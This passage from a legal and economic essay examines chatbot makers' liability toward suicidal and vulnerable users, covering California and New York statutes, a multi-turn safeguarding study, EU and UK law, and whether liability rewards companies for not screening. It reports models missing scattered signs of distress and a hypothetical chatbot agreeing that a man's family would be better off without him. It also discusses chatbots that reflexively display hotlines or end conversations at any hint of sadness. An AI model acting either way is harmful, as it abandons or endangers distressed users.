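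SB 243 requires a protocol and a referral to a crisis service, but it does not require a company to alert parents or schools. The company's alleged failure to alert them is therefore not in itself a breach. To win on this claim, Emma has to show another failure, such as AI Mode not referring her to help when she expressed suicidal thoughts. The failure to alert may be more useful in negligence, where a jury can ask whether a reasonable company would have told an adult.

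Google may also argue that AI Mode is a search tool and not a companion chatbot. SB 243 exempts bots used only for "productivity and analysis related to source information", and a girl who sends thousands of messages about her despair is using the product for something else. Emma seems to have a stronger case on the three duties towards known minors. Google would struggle to claim that it did not know she was a child, because she used a school account of the kind it supplies for schoolchildren. A break reminder might have helped her, since her chats allegedly ran late into the night and she asked how to stop her "addiction" to talking with AI.

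### Negligence per se

Emma's lawyers could also plead negligence per se, as the Shamblins do, and use a breach of SB 243 to show that Google was careless. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist cannot easily argue that a reasonable driver would have done the same. In California, the law presumes carelessness if the plaintiff shows four things:

- The defendant violated a statute or regulation.
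- The violation caused the injury.
- The injury is of the kind that the statute was meant to prevent.
- The plaintiff belongs to the group that the statute was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

A suicidal user who received no crisis referral fits the last two conditions well. Causation is as hard to prove as in any other suicide case. The woman with epilepsy fails the third condition even if the company had no suicide protocol, because the legislature did not require the protocol for the purpose of preventing seizures.

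Negligence per se adds fairly little where a statute already lets injured people sue, as SB 243 does. It could matter more in New York, where an injured user might cite the statute's duty to detect in a negligence suit. The company would object that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general. The statute's wording is also a problem for the user, because it requires "reasonable efforts", and a jury would decide much the same question in an ordinary negligence case.

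Obeying SB 243 does not conclusively prove that a company was careful, because under its terms the statute does not relieve a company of duties under other law. A chatbot may satisfy the referral rule by displaying a crisis number. If it then agrees with a man that his family would be happier without him, a jury could still find the company careless because of that reply.

### Distress that users never state outright

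The referral duties in both states begin when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Many people never do so explicitly. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how chatbots respond when a user reveals distress gradually and in passing.

The researchers and three community mental health support workers in London designed nine scenarios, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of seriousness. In each, the user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or making dinner from an egg and some pasta, and drops five hints that something is wrong. In the mildest depression scenario, for example, he mentions not sleeping well. No single hint amounts to a crisis, but the five together should cause concern.

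In one version of each conversation, all five hints appeared in the user's 21st message. In another, they were spread over the 1st, 6th, 11th, 16th and 21st messages. Everything else the user wrote was the same. Two of the support workers independently decided how strongly a chatbot should respond, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. Where they disagreed, the researchers used the lower standard. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models, including a control version with no hints.

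| Model | Met the standard with hints in one message | Met the standard with hints spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Spreading out the hints made almost no difference to what the support workers expected, but it greatly changed how most of the models responded. Grok 4.3 failed to acknowledge the distress in 57% of the spread-out conversations, compared with 1% when the hints came together. GPT-5.5 did better than its 3% implies, because it made at least a gentle suggestion of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers usually wanted more.

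Peart and colleagues criticise the California and New York laws for covering only expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm. On this evidence the criticism is fair, and it applies to more than suicide. If a user believed that federal agents were watching him, as Jonathan Gavalas allegedly did, but never mentioned harming himself, neither law's referral rule would apply, and a company could comply with both laws without doing anything to help him.

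AB 1988 would have closed only part of this gap. Its "contextual analysis" would have helped a company interpret an ambiguous remark, but the bill would still have required a statement that indicated an intent or desire to cause harm. It would not have covered a user who mentioned only bad sleep, poor appetite and missed classes.

A statute could require a mild response to hints of depression and keep stronger measures, such as contacting a parent, for explicit statements, so that companies need not treat every tired student as an emergency. For the mildest hints, the support workers wanted only a gentle suggestion of support, which does little harm if the user turns out to be fine. Trained people miss these signs too. The study cites figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate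 risk when they last saw them.

The results may be more useful in court than in a legislature. A plaintiff with a design claim could cite the best-performing model as evidence that a safer design was feasible, because it usually responded well even when the hints were scattered across messages. The other five models all scored better when the hints were in one message, which suggests that they could recognise more of the danger when the hints appeared together. That supports the Raines' argument that OpenAI should have analysed whole conversations, not just single messages.

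Defendants would have several objections. The researchers tested the models without the safety software, memory and instructions that companies add to their finished products, so ChatGPT itself might have done better than GPT-5.5. Another Claude model graded the replies, and the two Claude models tested scored best. One of the researchers checked 80 grades by hand and agreed closely with them, so serious bias is less likely but still possible. The conversations were also short, and all were in the voice of one young English speaker. These objections don't explain why the same model, graded in the same way, did much worse when the hints were spread out.

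### The EU and the UK

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has instead banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of distorting that person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that the company meant to exploit anyone or knew who the user was. But the ban does not require companies to look for vulnerable users, and a company could argue that its system did not "exploit" a vulnerability it had not detected. The ban also may not cover a sudden suicidal crisis in a healthy adult, because that may not count as a disability, although a long-term mental illness can.

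The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with one another. Peart and colleagues note that it now applies to generative AI services, but that its narrow definitions have so far excluded general-purpose assistants. If Parliament closes this gap, companies would have to deal with content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm. Because this duty would concern what the chatbot writes, a user who only hinted at his distress might still go unnoticed. Until then, an English user injured by a general-purpose chatbot will have to rely largely on product liability and on negligence cases such as *Haley* and *Paris*.

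## Whether liability rewards companies for not knowing

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can allege that OpenAI knew of the danger because its software flagged the killer's account and its staff read her conversations. They would have a weaker case if OpenAI had never monitored her account. In the Florida State University litigation, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. A company's lawyers could compare the two cases and conclude that it is legally safer not to monitor users' conversations.

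Lior, in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, worries that companies might monitor less for this reason. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Knowing that a user is vulnerable increases what the law requires of a company.
2. Doing what the law requires costs money, and so does failing to do it.
3. A company can choose how much it learns about its users.
4. A company that does not learn of a user's vulnerability avoids these costs.
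5. Therefore, companies that want to save money will learn less about their users.

People who make this argument often leave out the fourth premise, and it is the one that most needs defending.

### Testing the premises

Knowledge increases what the law requires. Stepney council had to give Edward Paris goggles because it knew about his bad eye. But negligence law usually treats a company as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed, so the incentive to stay ignorant is strongest where a rule requires actual knowledge. *Nguyen* requires actual knowledge before a university must act to prevent a suicide. A court could also interpret California's duties towards users whom a company "knows" to be minors as requiring actual knowledge, and a plaintiff usually has to prove something close to it to get punitive damages.

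The premise about cost is true, but the precaution may be the smaller expense. Telling a woman with epilepsy that an animation flashes costs almost nothing. A company may worry more about the records it creates by looking for signs of vulnerability, such as the 377 flags that Adam Raine's parents now rely on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that fear of liability leads organisations to bury forensic findings so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence. It says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance and no reason to expect AI to be different. A company with this fear has a reason not to investigate even when the precaution would be free.

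Companies can only partly choose what they learn about their users, which weakens the argument that liability rewards them for not knowing. A chatbot has to process a message to answer it, and users disclose their illnesses without being asked. The company can still decide whether software classifies the messages, how long to store them, and whether staff read the ones that look dangerous. Storing less can hurt the business, because a chatbot that remembers its users is more useful to them. The law also removes some of the choice. New York requires companies to look for suicidal users, and California will treat a developer as knowing the age range that an app store sends it.

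Whether a company saves money by not knowing which users are vulnerable depends on the legal rule. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness as a defence, given clear evidence that serious harm is already occurring. I think she is right about the outcome, but the wilful blindness test fits poorly because a company that never screens its users has no belief about any particular one. Constructive knowledge is a better basis for liability. If a company knows that some of its users are suicidal and could identify them at reasonable cost, a jury can decide that it should have identified them.

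### Cubby and Stratton Oakmont

Courts have sometimes treated a company better because it did not review the content it distributed. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the online service CompuServe carried Rumorville, a newsletter of broadcasting gossip, in a forum that another company managed for it. CompuServe did not read each issue before it went online. The makers of a rival service sued CompuServe for defamation. A federal judge in New York compared CompuServe to a bookshop or library, which is liable for distributing a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamation. CompuServe had neither knowledge nor reason to know, so it won without a trial.

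Prodigy, a competing service, moderated its content more closely. It presented itself as suitable for families, published content guidelines, screened posts for offensive words, and let bulletin board leaders delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a brokerage firm sued Prodigy because an anonymous user had accused the firm of fraud. A New York trial judge held that Prodigy's control over its boards made it a publisher, like a newspaper, so the firm did not have to show that Prodigy knew about the post.

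Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that if *Stratton Oakmont* had stood, sensible lawyers would have told online services not to moderate at all. Congress overrode that ruling the following year with Section 230. Techdirt thinks chatbot companies now face the same problem, because a company that builds a system to help people in distress risks a lawsuit every time the system is used.

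The comparison is useful but proves less than Techdirt suggests. Prodigy lost because it had tried to control what appeared on its boards, not because it had learned something about the post. The case is therefore better evidence that courts can punish effort than that they punish knowledge. A chatbot company would face the same risk if adopting a suicide policy made it responsible for every suicidal user. In *Calvert*, the High Court was not persuaded by a similar argument about William Hill's gambling policy.

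A chatbot company also cannot put itself in CompuServe's position by giving up moderation. CompuServe distributed a newsletter that other people had written. The judge's comparison to a bookshop would not fit ChatGPT, because ChatGPT writes its own replies and would still do so if OpenAI switched off every safety system.

### Shavell's analysis of the incentive to learn

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, gave the question a general treatment. He considered someone who does not know whether an activity is dangerous but can find out at a fixed cost, for example by paying for more laboratory tests. Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015), in *Learning by Negligence*, summarise his results. Whether people have the right incentive to find out depends on the liability rule:

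| Rule | Incentive to find out |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for all the harm | Right |
| Negligence, judged by the care that would be best for someone who had learned as much as they should | Right |
| Negligence, where failing to learn enough is itself a ground of liability | Right |
| Negligence, judged by the care that was best given what the person actually knew | Wrong |
| Negligence, judged by the care that was best given the true risk | Wrong |

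Strict liability gives a company a reason to test for risks because the company pays for every injury it causes. If a test would prevent $10 million of harm, the company saves money by running it whenever it costs less than that. A rule based on actual knowledge discourages testing because what the company learns can only raise the standard it has to meet, so it would pay for the test and then for any precautions the results require.

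Judging people by the true risk can fail for a less obvious reason. Someone who discovers the risk and takes proper care avoids all liability, even for injuries that still happen. Information can therefore be worth more to them than to society, and they may spend too much on getting it.

Constructive knowledge closely resembles the second rule in the table, so on Shavell's analysis the ignorance argument is a poor objection to ordinary negligence law, though it is a good objection to a law that counts only actual knowledge.

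His model concerns a fact about an activity that a company needs to discover only once, such as whether a chemical is toxic. A chatbot company has to keep finding out about individual users. The reasoning still applies if screening users replaces testing the chemical, but the company then has to pay for screening every year, and the results are often wrong.

Goeschl and Pfrommer point out that some risks of a new technology become apparent only when people use it, not in laboratory tests. They show that a well-designed negligence rule can then be better than strict liability, which may deter people from using the technology before anyone has learned whether it is dangerous. This seems relevant to chatbots, since OpenAI's one-question tests did not reveal how GPT-4o behaved in long conversations. But Goeschl and Pfrommer assume that experience with a product becomes public, whereas most of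 the evidence about conversations that go wrong is on the companies' own computers. Allowing more use adds much less to public knowledge if the companies keep what they learn to themselves.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1,000 users at serious risk. If the company does nothing, the product will injure ten of them in a year, and each injury will cause a $5 million loss. Screening conversations and responding properly would cost the company $3 million and prevent five of the ten injuries.

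For society as a whole, screening is clearly worthwhile. It reduces the total cost from $50 million to $28 million, which consists of $25 million for the remaining injuries and $3 million for the screening. The company's own costs depend on the rule:

| When the company is liable | Cost of not screening | Cost of screening | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it actually knew | $0 | $3 million | Not screening |
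| If it knew or should have known | $25 million | $3 million | Screening |
| For every injury, whatever it knew | $50 million | $28 million | Screening |

If only actual knowledge counts, the ignorance argument is correct. If the company doesn't screen, it never knows which users are at risk, so it owes nothing and saves $3 million. Its worst option would be to screen and then ignore the results, because it would be liable for injuries it knew were likely and could have prevented.

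Under the second rule, a company that does not screen pays for the five injuries that reasonable care would have prevented. If it screens and responds properly, it has not been careless and owes nothing for the five that still occur. Under the third rule, the company pays for every injury, and screening halves what it pays. Under either rule, screening makes the company $22 million better off, which equals the gain to society.

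The third row describes strict liability as economists usually define it. American product liability law is less strict because the plaintiff still has to prove a defect. If a jury would find the chatbot defective without screening and safe enough with it, the company's costs would be closer to those in the second row.

### What the figures depend on

The $25 million in the second row assumes that a court can tell which five of the ten injured users screening would have saved, which may not be possible. Each user has a 50% chance of being one of the five, just short of "more likely than not". If they had only these statistics, all ten would lose, and the company would pay nothing for failing to screen. If screening prevented six injuries, each user would have a 60% chance, all ten could win, and the company would then owe $50 million. The usual rule on causation can therefore undo the incentive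 that constructive knowledge provides, unless families have evidence about the individual, such as Adam Raine's messages about wanting someone to stop him.

The table also assumes that everyone who has a good claim sues and recovers the full loss. Many people won't sue, and others will settle for less. If injured users recovered, on average, less than 12% of what the law entitled them to, not screening would be cheaper under all three rules. A start-up with $2 million in the bank would also rather risk a $25 million bill than spend $3 million on screening, because it can lose only the $2 million it has.

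The economics paper *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) considers a regulator who can penalise a firm only after harm occurs, and only up to a cap. It finds that under any rule that gives firms no reason to misrepresent what they know, firms that are initially more worried about a product gather more evidence before launching it. This is desirable because a company whose early tests look bad should keep testing, whereas the ignorance argument implies that it will stop.

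Liability insurance can weaken the incentive too. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that when insurance is available, tort law may not give people enough reason to learn about the risks they create. Someone who investigates may discover a risk that is expensive to reduce, and insurance makes staying uninformed more attractive. In the invented example, a company whose insurer would pay the $25 million might not bother to screen. The insurer could prevent this by charging more to companies that don't screen. Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that insurers commonly renew policies each year and can raise premiums for customers with bad records.

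Even strict liability can discourage testing if the results might leak. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, finds that it gives a seller reason to test too much in secret, so that it can fix or drop a harmful product before the public notices. But it also gives the seller reason to test too little, because a whistleblower might reveal a bad result. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for chatbots.

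The incentive can also change after a product is on sale. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2004) argues that product liability law gives manufacturers poor incentives to recall products when new information about their dangers emerges. A chatbot company can fix problems more easily than a car maker because it can update its product for everyone overnight. It has less reason to avoid discovering a problem that is cheap to fix, but it still has some reason if the discovery would prove that last year's version was dangerous.

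### Blunt messages and ended conversations

Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that liability will make chatbots worse at helping people. They say companies cannot prevent every suicide and will instead try to protect themselves by displaying the number for the American crisis line, 988, at any hint of distress, or by ending the conversation. Some people find this humiliating, or already know about the crisis line and came to the chatbot for something else. Miers and Yeh also predict that companies will invest less in detecting suicidal users.

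They are right that chatbots help some people. In a study they cite of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another, of people aged 12 to 21, 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and over 92% of those had found it helpful. These results are self-reported, and someone a chatbot has badly harmed may not be alive to answer a survey. But nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek treatment, so many users would have nobody to turn to without a chatbot.

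One reason to take their prediction seriously is that some mistakes leave a plaintiff more evidence than others. If a chatbot talks to a man for three hours and he then kills himself, his family has a long transcript to show the jury. If it gives him a crisis line's number and ends the conversation, the transcript is short and looks responsible, even if the abrupt ending hurt him. A cautious company lawyer would therefore prefer that the chatbot end the conversation.

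Suppose that, in the invented example, a crude system that displays a crisis number whenever a user sounds sad costs $500,000 and prevents only one of the ten injuries. If juries accept it as reasonable care, the company will choose it over the better system because it saves $2.5 million. The total cost to society is then $45.5 million instead of $28 million. Under strict liability, the company would bear the full $45.5 million if it chose the crude system, so it would buy the better one. The problem Miers and Yeh describe therefore seems to come from a standard of care that is too easy to satisfy with a token measure, and reducing liability would not fix that.

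Their claim about detection is also hard to reconcile with their claim about hotlines, because a company has to detect distress, at least crudely, to respond to it with a crisis number. Their argument gives us reason to expect that companies will detect distress poorly, but not that they will stop detecting it.

Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider a liability shield like Section 230. They warn that regulatory pressure has led the large social media services to restrict or ban discussion of suicide, driving it to places with less support. But Section 230 already protects those services from most suits over what their users post. They restricted the discussions anyway, which suggests that a shield would not stop chatbot companies from doing the same.

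Their argument does have force against strict liability. Suppose the chatbot in the example injures 10 people but prevents 12 other injuries of the same kind. Nobody pays the company for the people it helped, but under strict liability it must pay for everyone it harmed, so it might exclude vulnerable users altogether. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. That may have been the right decision for that product, but if companies generally excluded vulnerable users, a lot of lonely people would lose something they found useful. Ordinary negligence law handles this better because a careful company does not have to pay for injuries that care would not have prevented.

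### The privacy cost of looking

The example left out the privacy users lose when the company screens them. To find its 1,000 vulnerable users, the company has to examine everyone's conversations. If it has a million users, the $22 million gain from screening comes to $22 per user. If the average user would pay more than that to keep the company from examining her chats, screening does more harm than good. The loss of privacy doesn't hurt the company unless users leave, so liability could make it screen too much as well as too little.

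How much users would object to screening probably depends on what it leads to. A program that reads a message and makes the chatbot's next reply more careful intrudes very little, because the chatbot had to process the message anyway. An employee reading the conversation intrudes more, and telling a relative or the police is more serious still. Techdirt (2025) objected to OpenAI's policy of referring some users to the police, partly because police involvement can harm someone who is suicidal, and doubted that OpenAI's staff would know when a referral was likely to help.

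Monitoring can also discourage the disclosures it is meant to detect. Miers and Yeh point out that fear of unwanted intervention already keeps some people from calling crisis lines, and that people speak more openly to chatbots partly because companies seldom contact the police. If users learn that strangers may read their messages, some will stop making these disclosures. In the example, the $3 million would be wasted only if 88% of the disclosures disappeared, so a modest decline would not defeat the case for screening. But that calculation leaves out the effect on people who stop disclosing, who may be worse off than they would be without monitoring.

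The constitutional problem Lior raises, that governments might collect what companies find, also depends on what companies must do with the information. If the law required companies to search private conversations and report what they found to the police, a court might treat the companies as agents of the state, which generally needs a warrant to search. A duty to screen conversations only to improve the chatbot's replies would not give the police any information.

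The privacy objection is a strong argument against requiring people to read chats or companies to report them, except in grave cases, but a weak argument against requiring the software to take into account what a user has just said.

### What companies have done

At least in public, OpenAI did more to learn about users' vulnerability once the lawsuits began, the opposite of what we would expect if liability made companies avoid knowledge. The Raines sued in August 2025. In September, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let a parent link an account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the company's staff see signs of acute distress. In October, it published its estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. In January 2026, it began rolling out age prediction, which uses signals such as when someone is active to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor. It later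 introduced safety summaries and Trusted Contact.

Each of these gives OpenAI information that a plaintiff could use against it. A company that predicts a user is 15 will find it hard to argue later that it thought he was an adult. This is good evidence that liability doesn't always make companies avoid learning which users are vulnerable.

It is much weaker evidence that liability makes companies try harder to identify vulnerable users. California and New York were adopting chatbot laws in the same months, newspapers were reporting the deaths, and OpenAI may have wanted to prevent more of them. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to learn about its users. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that age checks would allow the company to relax its restrictions for adults. Memory features make a chatbot more useful, and OpenAI introduced them well before the Raines sued. To isolate the effect of liability,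 we would need to know what the company would have done without the lawsuits.

The published figures are also limited because companies choose what to publish. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) modelled firms that face no liability and can choose whether to disclose what they know about their products' risks. In their model, firms reveal favourable information and withhold the rest. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because it may never have investigated the risks. OpenAI's estimate that over a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning seems unfavourable, but it appeared in an announcement that an updated model handled such conversations much better. A company with no improvement to report might have withheld the figure.

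Retention policies are also ambiguous evidence of whether companies try to avoid knowing about dangerous users. OpenAI's usual policy has been to erase a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, unless the company has a legal or security reason to keep it. This protects privacy but also destroys potential evidence. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said in 2025 that it would keep conversations flagged for breaking its rules for up to two years, and the scores its software gave them for up to seven. A company trying to avoid knowing about dangerous users would presumably delete those records first.

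However, in September 2025, a group of current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had discouraged or interfered with research into the dangers its virtual reality products posed to children. Meta denied suppressing research. If the allegation is true, the lawyers' conduct is consistent with the ignorance argument. Public announcements can't settle the matter, because they reveal the safety features a company launches but not the studies its lawyers advised against or the classifiers it never built.

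American law on child sexual abuse images is a better comparison because it creates almost exactly the incentive the argument describes. An online service must report these images to a national clearinghouse once it has actual knowledge of them, but it does not have to search for them. In 2023, Facebook and Instagram together made about 29 million reports, while Apple made 267, according to the clearinghouse. Apple considered a system for detecting such images in customers' photo libraries but dropped it in 2022 after objections about privacy.

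Facebook and Instagram searched extensively although the law didn't require them to, perhaps because the software is cheap and advertisers and the public would have been appalled if they hadn't. Apple's low figure may be due more to encryption and its reputation for privacy than to fear of liability. The comparison suggests that a rule based on actual knowledge doesn't make every company avoid searching. But the rule lets each company decide whether to search, so their customers get very different protection.

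### Three remedies

A legislature could remove the reward for ignorance by requiring companies to screen users, as New York does for suicidal thoughts. A company that doesn't screen would then break the law whether or not it knows that any particular user is vulnerable. New York's maximum penalty for a full year would exceed the $3 million that screening costs in the invented example. But it is easier for a statute to make companies screen than to make them screen well. A company that fears penalties only from the attorney general may buy the cheapest program that counts as a reasonable effort.

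Another option is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The conditions are crucial, as the example shows:

| Rule | Cost of not screening | Cost of screening |
|---|---|---|
| New York's maximum penalty for a year, with no private suits | $5.5 million | $3 million |
| Immunity for every company | $0 | $3 million |
| Immunity only for companies that screen and respond carefully | $25 million | $3 million |

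Immunity for every company produces the same figures as a rule that counts only actual knowledge. Immunity removes the fear that detecting a vulnerable user will lead to a lawsuit, but it also removes any legal reason to detect one. Techdirt credits Section 230 with encouraging companies to moderate, and the statute did end the penalty for moderating that *Stratton Oakmont* had imposed. Since *Zeran*, though, it has generally protected services that ignore complaints as well as those that act on them. Similar immunity for chatbots would have the same defect, since it would protect companies whether or not they tried to detect vulnerable users.

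A conditional safe harbour avoids this, but the figures in the last row are the same as those for a negligence rule based on constructive knowledge, because a company that screens and responds carefully is not negligent. The safe harbour can add certainty if the statute says in advance how accurate the screening must be and what a careful response involves. That would help companies that would otherwise end conversations out of fear. The danger is that companies will go on meeting a standard that is out of date within a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity for companies with a certificate of compliance, and favours clearer liability, mandatory disclosure and an easy way to report incidents anonymously.

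A narrower safe harbour could protect only a company's own safety research. Congress did something similar for hospitals in 2005. Reports that hospitals prepare for outside patient safety organisations are generally privileged, so that staff can discuss mistakes frankly, but the patient's medical records remain available to her lawyers. An AI company could likewise study how often its chatbot fails suicidal users without having to give the study to every plaintiff. The flags and conversations from the plaintiff's own account would stay available, because they are often the only evidence of what the company could have done for that person. This seems to me the most promising version, because it addresses the fear of creating evidence, which is the most plausible part of the ignorance argument, and harms injured users less than immunity would. They would still lose access to studies showing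 that the company knew its chatbot was dangerous, which can be the best evidence in a design claim.

The remaining remedy protects users who don't want to be watched. An adult could choose a setting in which the company keeps no memory of her chats and no employee reads them, and she could not later sue it for failing to connect what she said in March with what she said in May. The company could then offer her privacy without being punished for it. If 40% of the at-risk users in the example chose this setting, and they were as likely as the others to be injured, screening would prevent three injuries instead of five and would still be worth $15 million.

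But the users who decline monitoring may well be the ones in most danger. A company could also steer people towards this setting to reduce its liability, so the setting should protect the company only if the user makes a clear choice and the company gives her no incentive to choose it. Children should not be able to choose it for themselves. Nor should the setting excuse a harmful reply within a single conversation, because the chatbot can take account of what the user has just said without memory or a human reviewer. If the woman with epilepsy declines monitoring, tells the chatbot about her condition and asks for an animation two messages later, declining monitoring does not mean she has agreed to a flashing animation.

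A user who declines monitoring also cannot waive other people's protection. The man who stalked the plaintiff in the Doe case would presumably have declined it. An exception for threats to other people would cover his case, but the company would then have to screen every user's chats for threats, including those of users who had declined monitoring.
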